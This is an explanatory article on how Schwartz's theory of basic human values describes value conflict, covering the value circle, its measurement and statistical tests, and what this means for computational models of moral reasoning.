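# Conflicts between human values in computational models of moral reasoning

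## What a value is and when two values conflict

Human values are broad goals, such as security, independence or respect for custom, that people use to judge actions across many situations. These values often conflict. Someone who moves abroad for independence may leave a family custom with nobody to carry it on, but staying would mean giving up some independence. Computational models of moral reasoning are programs that judge or choose actions using a formal account of what matters morally. If that account contains several values, the designers must decide how the program handles cases where promoting one value means setting back another. Many designers use the values in a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which distinguishes ten basic values and places them in a circle, with opposed values on opposite sides.

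Researchers mean different things by "value". In *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values*, Morgan and Wyner surveyed research on software that reasons with values and found that authors often leave the term undefined, so that it stands for whatever the software prefers. Authors who do define it mostly describe values as abstract principles that guide behaviour. That definition, which would also cover many rules and habits, is broader than Schwartz's.

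### The features of a value

Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and serve people as guiding principles. In a later summary, *Understanding values*, he lists six features that all values share:

- A value is a belief, but one that carries feeling. People who prize independence do not stay calm when someone threatens it.
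- It refers to a desirable goal and so motivates action.
- It applies across situations. Honesty, if it is a value for someone, matters at work and at home.
- It serves as a standard for judging actions, policies, people and events.
- It has a place in an order of importance. Each person has such an order, and it is part of what makes people different from one another.
- It guides action together with other values, according to their relative importance, because almost anything a person does bears on more than one of them.

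The last feature explains why conflict between values is normal. Schwartz adds that people are seldom aware of their values in everyday decisions. They notice them when an act they are considering would serve one value they cherish but go against another.

When two of a person's values conflict, the person has to choose between two goods. Roccas and Sagiv (2017) point out in *Values and Behavior* that people find even their lowest-ranked values somewhat desirable. Power comes last in most societies that researchers have surveyed, yet students, teachers and national samples gave it average ratings between 2.35 and 2.39 on a scale from −1 (opposed to one's values) through 0 ("not important") to 7 ("of extreme importance"). A model therefore gets the psychology wrong if it treats the losing value in a conflict as worthless or as a temptation to resist.

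Priorities are also fairly stable. Roccas and Sagiv cite correlations of 0.67 to 0.94 between people's ratings one month apart, and 0.50 to 0.66 over two years (1 would be perfect stability). A model can therefore reasonably treat a person's priorities as fixed while she makes one decision. Treating them as fixed for life is harder to defend, because emigration sometimes changes them considerably, and one 30-minute exercise raised the importance participants gave to benevolence for at least four weeks.

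### Preferences, norms, goals and traits

A preference compares options, and a value can supply the reason for the comparison. In Morgan and Wyner's example, someone prefers apples to oranges, perhaps because of taste. Taste can also help that person choose between pears and plums, which the preference for apples can't do. This distinction matters when building a system from records of people's choices. For example, two shoppers may both choose the apple, one for its taste and the other for its price, and their choices will look identical until the price goes up.

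*Acceptable Misalignment* (2026), a paper on making autonomous systems act in keeping with human values, assumes for this kind of reason that the right target is values rather than preferences, and cites earlier work for the argument. Using values instead of preferences still requires comparison, though. Morgan and Wyner observe that a system that works with taste still needs some representation of how much taste matters.

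Norms are closer to instructions than values are. In most research on value-based reasoning, a norm mirrors a social convention or a law and permits, requires or forbids particular conduct. "The eldest child takes over the shop" is a norm. One person might defend it by appeal to tradition, and another by appeal to security, if the shop is the family's only income. Nobody who writes norms can foresee every situation, so an agent (a program that acts on its own) may sometimes need to break one, and its values can give it grounds for doing so. A person can also value following norms for its own sake, since conformity, one of Schwartz's ten values, means restraint from conduct that would upset others or violate social expectations.

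Values are harder to distinguish from goals, because Schwartz calls values goals. But values are broader than specific goals. A person can finish pursuing a specific goal, such as earning a degree or selling a house, but can't finish pursuing a value such as independence. Zurek and Mokkas, whose work Morgan and Wyner review, mark this difference by calling a goal "unreachable" when an agent should promote a value as much as possible, and "practical" when the agent aims at an achievable situation that satisfies the broader goal.

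A personality trait describes what someone is like, which may differ from what they think is important. Roccas and Sagiv mention a person who is more introverted than he would like to be. People rarely feel that way about their values. When researchers asked two samples how satisfied they were with their own values, the averages were 4.32 and 4.36 out of 5. People also use traits to explain what they did ("I helped her because I'm an agreeable person") and values to justify it ("I think it's important to help").

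Survey researchers have found it especially hard to separate values from attitudes, which are judgements of specific things. According to the European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023), most studies have measured values through attitude questions about single domains such as religion, politics or work, partly because they lacked a theory of the underlying motives. An example from Schwartz shows how such a theory can relate one attitude to several competing values. More than 35,000 participants in the European Social Survey of 2002–3 rated their agreement with the statement that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Agreement was associated with giving high priority to universalism and hedonism, and disagreement with giving high priority to conformity and tradition.

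### Opposition, conflict and disagreement

"Value conflict" commonly refers to at least three different things, and a program that can handle one may be unable to handle the others.

Motivational opposition is a general relation between two values, in which pursuing one tends to work against the other. In Schwartz's examples, seeking success for oneself is likely to get in the way of helping others, and seeking novelty is likely to undermine old customs. From here on, "value conflict" refers to a conflict within a particular choice, where no available option is best for both of two relevant values. Disagreement over priorities occurs when two or more people rank the same values differently.

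Each can occur without the other two. Stimulation and tradition are opposed in Schwartz's theory, but a woman can keep every religious holiday with her parents and spend her summers climbing in countries new to her. If the holidays and the climbing never overlap, she has no value conflict to resolve, and her parents may rank the two values just as she does. Schwartz writes that people do pursue competing values, but through different acts, at different times and in different settings.

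Benevolence (care for the people close to oneself) and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) are neighbours in the circle, and an act that serves one usually does not harm the other. These compatible values can still conflict, as when a doctor with one free evening has to choose between sitting with her sick brother and working at a clinic for refugees. The conflict need not involve disagreement, because her brother may share her priorities exactly and find the choice as hard as she does.

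Suppose that the brother puts benevolence first, the doctor puts universalism first, and they want to donate to a clinic together. One clinic treats both their neighbours and strangers well, and the only other candidate treats both groups worse. They choose the first clinic because both values favour it. The values don't conflict in this choice, but the brother and the doctor still disagree about which value matters more. Their disagreement would show if one clinic were better for neighbours and the other for strangers.

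Researchers who model argument use the term "audience" for a party with its own ranking of values. Morgan and Wyner stress that each side in a dispute between audiences may reason soundly from its own ranking, so the dispute is not a logical error.

Some disputes that look like disagreements over priorities are about how to promote a shared value. Roccas and Sagiv note that people have invoked equality both for and against affirmative action (measures that favour members of disadvantaged groups). Two such opponents may give equality the same high rank but disagree about which policy promotes it. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a *value grounding function*, which measures how well things accord with a value, and a *value system*, which contains an agent's preferences among values. These opponents share a value system,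 at least regarding equality, but differ in grounding, so persuading either of them to rank equality higher would not settle their dispute.

### Implicit and explicit representation

Morgan and Wyner say that a system represents values implicitly when it behaves as its designers' values require but contains nothing that stands for those values. Their example is a model of school placement that runs on s(LAW), a tool for automated legal reasoning. The model is meant to improve educational equality, but it reasons about facts such as whether a student has a disability, not about equality itself.

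*Automated legal reasoning with discretion to act using s(LAW)* (Arias, Moreno-Rebato and colleagues, 2023) translates the admission criteria for publicly funded secondary schools in the Madrid region into logical form. Under these rules, a student obtains a place by meeting one common requirement (a large family, certain social benefits, or a disability in the family) and one specific requirement (such as a sibling at the school or a home in the same district), unless an exception applies. Under the exception, students from non-bilingual schools must hold an English certificate to enter the bilingual section.

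In one test case, a student from a large family, with siblings already at the school, fails to get a place because the certificate is missing. The program prints a full justification, rule by rule. A parent might object that the exception disadvantages children whose earlier school was not bilingual and reduces equality. The program cannot consider this objection because it has no term for equality. Someone has to notice the problem and rewrite the rules.

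The boundary is less clear than this suggests. The program accepts a criterion added by a school only if it has a proper purpose, which the rules define as promoting diversity, and is not unlawful. It accepts a criterion that favours foreign students. A criterion that favours one ethnic group also counts as promoting diversity, but the rules classify it as racial discrimination too, so the program rejects it and lists both facts in its justification. Two considerations conflict here, but lawmakers settled the conflict in advance. The program treats diversity as a yes-or-no label, with no degree or rank, and the prohibition always overrides it.

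Some systems include values among the things they reason about. Morgan and Wyner find two main forms of this explicit representation. In the more common one, values are objects in a set, V = {v₁, v₂, …, vₙ}, and a separate rule labels each available action as promoting a value, demoting it or leaving it unchanged. Values v₁ and v₂ conflict when one action promotes v₁ and demotes v₂, while the alternative does the reverse. In the other form, each value is a function that takes an action or a future state and returns a number. Two values f₁ and f₂ conflict when no available action *a* maximises both f₁(a) and f₂(a).

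Either form depends on information that somebody has to provide. *Value Lens* (de la Cruz Fernández, Karanik and Ossowski, 2025) treats this as a task in itself, because a system cannot assess how well its decisions reflect human values without identifying which values each available action promotes. A system can also represent values explicitly without representing the conflict between them. If a designer adds the numbers for all the values into one total before the system compares any actions, an action that is excellent for one value and terrible for another can get the same total as an action that is middling for both. The system then has no record of the difference.

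### Mira's choice

The following case and its numbers are invented. Mira can leave home to study abroad, stay to run the family shop and keep its customs, or wait a year before leaving. Her decision involves two values, self-direction and tradition. Self-direction means independent thought and action, and tradition means respect for the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion.

| | Self-direction | Tradition |
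|---|---|---|
| Leave | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Stay | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Defer for a year | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *Importance to Mira* | *0.8* | *0.7* |

All the numbers run from 0 to 1. The upper three rows show how well each option serves each value, and the bottom row shows Mira's value priorities. These scores and her priorities can change separately. A good university in her home town would add an option without changing her priorities, whereas a change of heart about the shop's customs might alter only the bottom row.

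Mira faces a value conflict because leaving is best for self-direction, staying is best for tradition, and no option reaches 0.9 on both. Deferring gives her a moderate amount of each. The conflict is among her own priorities, since the table doesn't include anyone else's. The scores for self-direction and tradition mirror each other across these three options, but this reflects only the particular choice between studying abroad and running this shop. Showing that the two values generally conflict would take evidence from many people and many other choices.

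## Schwartz's circle of values and its two oppositions

Schwartz used surveys to argue that values such as self-direction and tradition generally conflict. People in many countries rated how important various values are to them, and those who rated self-direction unusually high relative to their other values tended to rate tradition relatively low. Other pairs of values tended to rise together or showed little connection. Schwartz found that he could summarise all these relations by arranging ten values in a circle.

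### The ten values

Schwartz derives the values from three requirements that all people have to meet: their biological needs, the need to coordinate with one another, and the survival and welfare of their groups. Conformity, for instance, comes from coordination and group survival, because both require people to restrain impulses that would hurt others. Self-direction comes partly from the individual's need for mastery. Since the requirements are universal, Schwartz expects people in all cultures to recognise all ten values, though not to rank them alike.

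The table follows the circle round from self-direction, and universalism in the last row is next to self-direction in the first.

| Value | Goal | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Between openness to change and self-enhancement |
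| Achievement | Personal success by society's standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability for oneself, one's relationships and society | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint from acts that would upset others or break social expectations | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
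| Benevolence | The welfare of people one deals with regularly | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Self-transcendence |

The circle has two axes. The first opposes openness to change (independence and readiness for new experience) to conservation (order, self-restriction and resistance to change), which is not the same as political conservatism. The second opposes self-transcendence (concern for the welfare of others) to self-enhancement (the pursuit of one's own success and dominance).

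Hedonism shares features with both openness to change and self-enhancement, the groups on either side of it. It falls closer to openness to change in about two thirds of samples.

Tradition and conformity share one slice of the circle because both require people to put social expectations before their own wishes. Conformity concerns the people one deals with, such as parents or bosses, whose expectations can change, while tradition concerns customs and ideas handed down from the past. Mira is acting on conformity if she stays at home because leaving would upset her parents, and on tradition if she stays because she wants the shop's customs to continue. Conformity is nearer the centre of the circle and tradition is nearer the edge. Tradition is therefore further from the openness values on the far side, which Schwartz takes as a sign of stronger opposition.

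To test whether Schwartz's ten basic values were enough, researchers in 18 countries added values that they thought the survey might have missed. The additions correlated with existing values as expected, and no new basic value emerged. *Motivational Structure of Human Values* reports the same result for four local values in Brazil, although the analysis separated only nine types of value among 244 students and eight among 154 teachers. This kind of test is rather weak, because the analysis must place every added question somewhere on the map, usually near an existing value. In *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, Schwartz (1994) reviewed evidence from 97 samples in 44 countries. Even then, as de Wet (2022) notes, he conceded that nobody could settle definitively whether the list was complete.

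### Why the values fall in this order

The main principle of the circle is that values the same act can serve are close together, and values that get in each other's way are far apart. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a person who expresses both self-direction and stimulation by defying authority, but goes against conformity.

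The original theory also took account of whose outcomes a value concerns. Some values focus on outcomes for oneself, others on outcomes for other people or for established institutions. Schwartz later added a distinction between values that express growth, which motivate people most when they are free of anxiety, and values that protect the self against anxiety and threat. Together, focus and motivation produce the four groups:

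| | Growth | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Personal focus | Openness to change | Self-enhancement |
| Social focus | Self-transcendence | Conservation |

The opposed groups are diagonal to each other because they differ in both focus and motivation. Neighbouring groups share either a focus or a motivation, and a few values lie on the boundary between them. Achievement lies between protection and growth because someone can seek success to win admiration and power, which is protective, or to confirm her abilities, which is a form of growth. Security lies between the personal and the social because it covers both one's own safety and the stability of society.

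The circle also implies that if an attitude or behaviour correlates most positively with one value, its correlations with the other values should fall steadily in both directions around the circle. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) gives the example of religiosity, which usually correlates most positively with tradition and least positively, or most negatively, with hedonism. When a correlation departs from this pattern, Schwartz infers that several motives are influencing the behaviour. That inference may often be correct, but it makes a single departure weak evidence against the theory.

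The circle shows the order of the values but not the exact distances between them. Schwartz and his co-authors warned in 2012 that these distances may be unequal, so the value directly opposite another is not necessarily the one it conflicts with most. This matters for any software that calculates conflict from positions on the diagram.

### From ten values to nineteen

Before Schwartz proposed ten values, *Toward a Theory of the Universal Content and Structure of Values* reported seven types of values in Australia, Finland, Hong Kong, Spain and the United States, the same seven that researchers had earlier found in Germany and Israel. When he presented the ten in 1992, he called his partition of the circle "arbitrary" and wrote that a better one might replace it.

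He could say this without giving up the theory because he regards the circle as a continuum, like the colour wheel, which people can divide into four colours or forty. A researcher interested in broad political differences might use only the four groups, while one studying attitudes to nature would want a narrower value than universalism. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2012) had also explored finer divisions in *The number of distinct basic values and their structure assessed by PVQ-40*, using an existing questionnaire.

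Dividing the values more finely is useful if the narrower values relate differently to other variables, such as beliefs or age. In Italy, Spain and Germany, concern for the security of society strongly predicted the belief that immigration has bad consequences, but concern for personal security did not. In an Italian survey, universalism as a whole correlated only 0.09 with age. When Schwartz and his co-authors measured its parts separately in a similar Italian sample, concern for nature rose with age (0.26), as did concern for equality and justice (0.17), but tolerance fell (−0.13).

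To find the places to cut, Schwartz and colleagues looked for definitions with more than one component, inspected maps of values from 344 samples in 83 countries and consulted earlier statistical analyses. They arrived at 19 values:

| Original value | Values in the 2012 theory |
|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thought (cultivating one's own ideas and abilities); action (deciding what one does) |
| Stimulation | One value, unchanged |
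| Hedonism | One value, unchanged |
| Achievement | One value: success according to social standards |
| Power | Dominance (control over people); resources (control of material and social resources) |
| *Added* | Face (protecting one's public image and avoiding humiliation) |
| Security | Personal (safety in one's surroundings); societal (stability in wider society) |
| Tradition | One value: maintaining cultural, family or religious traditions |
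| Conformity | Rules (obeying laws and formal obligations); interpersonal (not upsetting or harming others) |
| *Added* | Humility (recognising one's insignificance in the larger scheme of things) |
| Benevolence | Dependability (being someone the group can rely on); caring (devotion to the group's welfare) |
| Universalism | Concern (equality, justice and protection for all); nature; tolerance |

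Older questionnaires already contained questions about face and humility, but researchers had counted the humility questions towards tradition, whose definition doesn't mention humility. Face filled a gap that had often appeared between power and security on earlier maps. Still, the ten values had left something out, and the search for missing local values had not revealed it.

The narrower values also allow more specific claims about which values conflict. Schwartz and his co-authors expect freedom of thought to conflict most with tradition, because insisting on traditional ideas limits what a person can think. They expect freedom of action to conflict more with obeying rules. Mira's score for self-direction combines both freedoms. If she could study the ideas she likes at home but not live as she likes there, the theory with narrower values would describe her choice differently.

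### From questionnaire to map

The Schwartz Value Survey presents people with abstract words, such as "equality" for universalism and "wealth" for power, each with a short explanation. Respondents read through a list, choose their most and least important values, and then rate the others against those two on the −1 to 7 scale described earlier. The method assumes that people have their values in mind as abstract ideas and can report them.

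Each portrait in the Portrait Values Questionnaire describes a person in a sentence or two, for example "It is important to her never to annoy anyone". Respondents rate how similar that person is to them, and researchers infer their values from these ratings. The first version had 40 portraits. The European Social Survey uses 21, and the versions written for the 19 values have 57 one-sentence portraits.

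Researchers often then correct for how each person uses the scale. One respondent may rate self-direction 6 and tradition 4, with an average of 5 across all values. Another may rate them 4 and 2, with an average of 3. Centring subtracts each person's average from each of their ratings, so both respondents now have +1 for self-direction and −1 for tradition. Schwartz treats the centred scores as value priorities. He recommends them for most purposes because an action usually depends on a trade-off between the values that favour it and those that count against it.

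The researchers then calculate the correlation between every pair of questions across all respondents. These correlations measure differences between people, so they don't show whether two opposed values also conflict within one person.

Multidimensional scaling turns the correlations into a map. Each question becomes a point, and a program moves the points until highly correlated questions are close together and weakly or negatively correlated ones are far apart. Much of the early work used smallest space analysis, a version that fits the order of the correlations rather than their exact size. A flat map usually can't match every correlation. Stress measures the remaining mismatch, with zero meaning a perfect match. The main 2012 map, based on 48 questions answered by 3,250 people in nine countries, had a stress of 0.19.

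The program doesn't group the questions into the ten values. Researchers do that by drawing lines on the finished map around the questions that should belong together, and the lines may bend. In the 2012 study, a value measured by three questions counted as distinct if a line could join its points while enclosing at most one question about another value. Such rules limit the researchers' freedom but don't remove it. Schwartz and his co-authors also gave the program a starting arrangement taken from the expected circle, which might have helped produce a circular map. They repeated the analysis with a different, standard starting arrangement and obtained very similar maps.

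### What centring does to the correlations

After centring, each person's scores add up to zero. If some of her values are above zero, others must be below it, so some negative correlations are unavoidable. Suppose that there are *k* values with equal variance σ² and the same centred correlation *r* between every pair. The sum of the scores never varies, so its variance must be zero:

kσ² + k(k − 1)rσ² = 0, and therefore r = −1/(k − 1).

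For ten values, *r* is −0.11. This figure would appear even if people saw no conflict between any of the values.

Other results are possible, as an invented example with the four groups shows. Let *m* be the average of a group's correlations with all four groups, including its correlation of 1 with itself. If *m* is the same for every group and the variances are equal, centring changes each correlation from *r* to (r − m)/(1 − m). In both rows below, *m* is 0.55.

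| | Neighbours, original | Opposites, original | Neighbours, centred | Opposites, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings with a circle | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.11 | −0.78 |
| Ratings without a circle | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.33 | −0.33 |

In the first row, people who rate openness to change highly also tend to rate conservation slightly higher than other people do. Centring turns this weak positive correlation into a strong negative one. The negative correlation is real as a description of priorities, because people who favour openness more relative to their other values tend to favour conservation less. It does not show that people who prize openness reject conservation.

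In the second row, centring makes every pair negative by the same amount. No group is more opposed to one group than to the others, so no circle appears. Centring can therefore make values in general look opposed, but in this example it can't make conservation in particular the opposite of openness.

In real ratings, one value may follow people's average ratings more closely than the others do. Centring then lowers its correlations by a different amount and may change its place on the map. The best check is to leave the ratings uncentred, as Schwartz and his co-authors did for their 2012 maps. The four groups still appeared in all 15 of their samples, with each opposed pair on opposite sides, which is good evidence that centring did not produce the arrangement. However, two values can be opposite each other on an uncentred map only because their correlation is less positive than the rest.

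### Tests across samples and countries

Schwartz (1992), in *Universals in the content and structure of values*, asked what people value, whether a list of values could be comprehensive, whether the values mean the same to different groups, and how they relate. Across 20 countries, he found that the types of value had reasonably similar meanings in most groups and that two dimensions organised them. Drawing on 88 samples from 40 countries, *Identifying culture-specifics in the content and structure of values* describes these two dimensions as virtually universal. The individual questions were less regular, and in the average sample about 16% of them fell outside the value they were meant to measure. Health fit especially poorly. Schwartz had assigned it to security, but it appeared far from security in 45% of the 255 samples that he and his colleagues later examined.

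One weakness of these early studies, as Bilsky and Janik explain in *The structural organization of human values*, was that they mostly used teachers, students and other convenient groups, not representative samples. Another was that they depended on researchers' visual judgement of the maps. Schwartz and Boehnke, in *Evaluating the structure of human values with confirmatory factor analysis*, describe their study as the first statistical test of the structure. Confirmatory factor analysis starts from a model in which each question reflects a particular hidden factor, here a value, and measures how well that model reproduces the observed correlations. Schwartz and Boehnke's results, from two sets of 23 samples, confirmed stimulation as a distinct value and supported dividing universalism into concern for nature and concern for society, a division Schwartz adopted in 2012.

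The 2012 study tested all 19 values on 6,059 people, about two thirds of them students, in 15 samples from ten countries. Nine of the samples answered on a six-point scale. For these, the first model scored 0.869 on the comparative fit index (CFI), where 1 is perfect and 0.90 is commonly considered reasonable. After the researchers removed nine questions and moved another to a different value, the CFI rose to 0.915. The six samples that used an 11-point scale reached only 0.892, perhaps because 13% of their answers were missing and the researchers had to estimate them. Two other measures of fit were acceptable in both sets of samples. Because Schwartz and his co-authors chose the changes after seeing the data, the better figures partly result from fitting the model to these particular people.

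On the maps, at least 17 of the 19 values formed separate regions in 80% of the samples. Every value fell within its expected group in every sample, but benevolence and universalism swapped places in all 15, putting benevolence next to self-direction and universalism next to the conservation values. The same swap had occurred, at least partially, in 58% of 112 samples given the 40-portrait questionnaire. Schwartz and his co-authors suggest, without claiming a definitive explanation, that protecting nature has become a social norm and a response to threat, which would draw universalism towards conservation. They also point out that their new benevolence questions concern people one chooses to be close to, not traditional groups such as the family. The swap doesn't affect the two values' opposition to self-enhancement, but it changes how far benevolence appears to be from tradition.

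Comparing averages between countries also requires the questions to work in the same way in each country. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* (Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues, 2014) examined this in eight countries. Only ten of the 19 values passed a strict test, but all 19 passed a more lenient one that allowed small differences between countries. The study reused data from the 2012 project, so it is not independent evidence for the circle.

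In 2021, Schwartz compared how often the different questionnaires separate the original ten values on a map:

| Questionnaire | Samples | All ten separate | At least eight separate, at most one neighbouring pair mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz Value Survey | 49 | 30% | 76% |
| Portrait questionnaire, 40 items | 97 | 44% | 88% |
| Portrait questionnaire, 21 items | 71 | 79% | 96% |
| Portrait questionnaire, 57 items | 90 | 80% | 92% |

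All 19 values were separate in 65% of the samples that answered the newest questionnaire. The 21-item version may have succeeded partly because its samples were larger. Each European Social Survey sample had over 1,000 people, whereas most of the other samples had between 150 and 300, and larger samples tend to separate the values better.

Bilsky, Janik and Schwartz concluded that the circle fits "somewhat less well" in less developed societies. Strack and Dobewall questioned this conclusion and wanted to know how much "somewhat" meant. Using 98 European Social Survey samples from 33 countries, they proposed a measure that separates people's general tendency to agree with questions from their positions on two dimensions, growth against protection and personal against social focus. Without this separation, a poor fit could reflect the way people answer questionnaires, a different organisation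 of values, or both.

### Overlapping values

The most persistent objection is that the questionnaires don't measure ten distinct values. Responses to the 21-item questionnaire fit the theory well when plotted on a map, but less well under factor analysis. *Bringing Values Back In* tested the questionnaire on representative samples from 20 countries, and this and related studies could separate only seven values: hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, security, and three merged pairs of neighbouring values (power with achievement, conformity with tradition, and benevolence with universalism). The two methods can disagree because a map can show two neighbouring regions even when the correlation between the underlying factors is close to 1.

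Knoppen and Saris (2009), in *Schwartz's Theory of Human Values*, blame the choice of questions. In the 40-portrait questionnaire, one power question describes someone who wants to be rich, while the other two describe people who want to be in charge. Wealth might equally be a source of power or a sign of achievement. A researcher who averages the three answers can't tell which part of "power" is responsible for a result. Knoppen and Saris fitted a ten-value model to the answers of 395 German students and obtained a comparative fit index (CFI) of 0.83. Their software found 78 possible errors in the model, far more than chance would explain. They proposed 15 narrower values but kept the circular order.

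Schwartz has accepted much of this criticism. He and his co-authors wrote in 2012 that he had deliberately chosen varied questions to cover the full breadth of each value, which had weakened the correlations among questions about the same value. They added that some overlap between neighbouring values was inevitable because the values form a continuum. To address these problems, they defined narrower values, splitting power into dominance and resources, for example, and made the questions about each value more alike. In the new data, no two of the 19 values correlated above 0.80. Saris, Knoppen and Schwartz later worked on the same problem in *Operationalizing the Theory of Human Values* (2013).

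If neighbouring values on a continuum ought to overlap, evidence that they do can't count against the theory, and the number ten loses any special status. Evidence that questions from opposite sides of the circle mix together would still count against the theory, but each merger in the 21-item questionnaire joined two values from the same group and left both axes intact. The ten values have weaker support than the axes. When Schwartz and his co-authors recombined their 19 values into the original ten, the CFI was 0.886 for the six-point scale and 0.860 for the 11-point scale. They kept the ten-value model because its other measures of fit were good and because the CFI tends to fall as models include more variables.

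## Whether opposed values conflict within one person

The negative correlation between self-direction and tradition across people does not by itself show that the two values work against each other whenever one person makes a decision. Many computational models are nonetheless built on that inference.

An invented example shows the gap. On each of three days, Ana, Ben and Cem rate how much self-direction and tradition mattered in what they did, from 0 (not at all) to 10. Each cell gives the self-direction rating, then the tradition rating.

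| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6, 1 | 7, 2 | 8, 3 | 7, 2 |
| Ben | 4, 3 | 5, 4 | 6, 5 | 5, 4 |
| Cem | 2, 5 | 3, 6 | 4, 7 | 3, 6 |

In a survey taken on any one of these days, the two values would have a perfect negative correlation, because Ana always has the highest score for self-direction and the lowest for tradition, and Cem the reverse. Within each person, however, the two values rise and fall together from day to day. Perhaps they spent day 1 on errands, while day 3 was a public holiday that left time for both family customs and personal projects. A program that used the survey to predict Ana's days would wrongly predict less self-direction on days when she scores higher on tradition.

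Real people may differ from these three, and only evidence about individuals can show whether they do. Skimina, Cieciuch and Revelle (2021), in *Between‐ and within‐person structures of value traits and value states*, argue that it is a simplification to verify the circle mostly by comparing people's general preferences, as researchers have done. A value trait is the importance of a value to someone in general, like the averages in the table. A value state is its importance to that person during a particular act. Traits and states can each have one structure across people and another within a person, so there are four structures to test.

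### The circle in one person's priorities

Borg, Bardi and Schwartz (2015), in *Does the Value Circle Exist Within Persons or Only Across Persons?*, looked for the circle in individuals' ratings. They used five samples, including a representative British sample, members of the US general population, and students in Britain and Iran. Their method, unfolding, maps people and values together, placing each person close to the values she rates highly and far from those she rates low. It doesn't assume that the values form a circle.

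The model represented most people well, and Borg and colleagues concluded that the circle exists within individuals. In 2014, Gollan and Witte had reached a similar conclusion about adults. Using two representative surveys, Borg, Hertel and Hermann largely confirmed in *Age and Personal Values* that values have the same order at different ages, although they expected older people to be closer to conservation.

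These results show that the circle can describe individuals as well as populations, but they concern general priorities rather than decisions. A person whose priorities follow the circle closely may seldom feel torn between opposed values. For example, someone who cares a lot about self-direction and little about tradition can leave home without much regret. Mira, however, feels torn because she rates self-direction at 0.8 and tradition at 0.7. If the circle fits most individuals, people who rate both of these values well above their others should be fairly rare.

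People whose priorities fit the circle less well seem to change their values more later. *Value Incoherence Precedes Value Change*, by Daniel, Bardi and colleagues, found this pattern in 13 combined samples of children and adolescents from seven cultures, with 7,126 participants. Discomfort at holding opposed values would produce this result, but so would careless answers, since a child who ticks boxes at random will look incoherent and will also give different answers next time.

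### How quickly people judge pairs of values

People may rate opposed values differently because they have a theory about which values go together and want to appear consistent. *Basic human values: Inter-value structure in memory* (Pakizeh, Gebauer and Maio, 2007) tried to avoid this problem by measuring response times, which are harder to adjust deliberately. In the first experiment, 44 students rated the importance of the values in 20 pairs, one value straight after the other. They counted backwards for ten seconds between pairs so that one pair wouldn't affect the next.

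The students rated the second value faster when it was similar or opposed to the first than when the two were unrelated. The evidence about opposed values was thin, however, because only two pairs were at the greatest distance, and both set achievement against benevolence (honest with intelligent, and ambitious with loyal). Freedom and devout, which set self-direction against tradition, counted as only moderately distant because the researchers measured distance by the number of value types between them. A later experiment with 48 students measured distance by the angle on Schwartz's map, where freedom and devout are 135° apart, and found the same pattern. The pattern remained after the researchers accounted for how closely related in meaning the students thought the two values were.

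The results suggest that people connect opposed values in memory, much as they connect "hot" with "cold". But similar values also sped up the ratings, so faster ratings can't show whether two values support or hinder each other.

The remaining experiment separated the two cases by asking 52 students which value in each pair was more important to them. They chose faster between opposed values than between similar ones. Pakizeh and his co-authors had predicted this, because opposed values usually differ in importance to a person, which makes them easy to rank. Anyone who takes slow or difficult choices as a sign of motivational opposition would therefore often confuse similar values with opposed ones. The doctor choosing between her sick brother and the refugee clinic may take longer than someone choosing between values on opposite sides of the circle.

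Another way to test whether people see opposed values as hindering each other is to have them judge arguments that link those values. In *Social values as arguments*, Maio, Hahn and colleagues (2014) put Schwartz's claim in terms of probability. If X and Y are opposed, pursuing Y should make X less likely, so P(X|Y) < P(X). If they are unrelated, pursuing Y should not affect the probability of X. An argument that creativity promotes social order, its opposite in this experiment, should therefore sound worse than one that creativity promotes social influence, which is unrelated to it.

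Sixty students rated such arguments from 1 to 10. The average rating was 6.48 for similar values, 6.02 for unrelated values and 5.75 for opposed values. The difference between unrelated and opposed values was in the predicted direction but could easily have arisen by chance (p ≈ 0.36). The students clearly thought that similar values support each other. It is much less clear whether they thought that opposed values conflict, but a study with 60 people and three topics would not reliably detect a small effect.

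### What happens when one value becomes more important

If two values are opposed within a person, making one more important to her should make the other less important. Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues (2009), in *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values*, tested this on 175 students at Cardiff University, excluding nine who were suspicious. Each student ranked 16 values, four from each of Schwartz's groups. Most then saw what they believed was the average ranking of other students, which placed one group of values at the top, and read a flattering description of people with those priorities. A control group did a memory task instead. Everyone then ranked 16 other values, again four from each group.

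Students who had seen self-transcendence at the top moved their own self-transcendence values up by an average of 2.34 places and their self-enhancement values down by 2.60, even though the second list contained none of the values in the description. Openness to change and conservation values hardly moved (−0.13 and +0.38), and neither change differed reliably from the control group's. The other conditions showed the same pattern. For example, when conservation was at the top, conservation values rose by 2.74 places and openness values fell by 2.17.

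When self-transcendence rose by 2.34 places, nearly all of the offsetting loss fell on the opposed group. Some loss was inevitable, because in a ranking one value can rise only if another falls, but that alone should have spread the loss over the other three groups, at about 0.78 places each. The students can't simply have copied this pattern from the false ranking, which placed the opposed values no lower, on average, than the unrelated ones. They may still have guessed from the description what sort of person was being praised and ranked the new values to match.

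Outside the laboratory, events can make several values more important to a person at once. Bardi, Lee and colleagues (2009), in *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*, explain why opposed values might still change in opposite directions. Suppose an employee's boss asks her to do something she objects to. Complying serves conformity and security, while refusing serves self-direction. If conformity and self-direction have both become more important to her, she will feel torn whenever this happens, and after enough of these conflicts she may let one of them become less important.

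Researchers measured people's values twice and mapped the changes in the ratings instead of the ratings themselves. The mismatch between the map and the data, called stress, should rise only slightly when the mapping program has to keep Schwartz's four groups of values in their expected regions.

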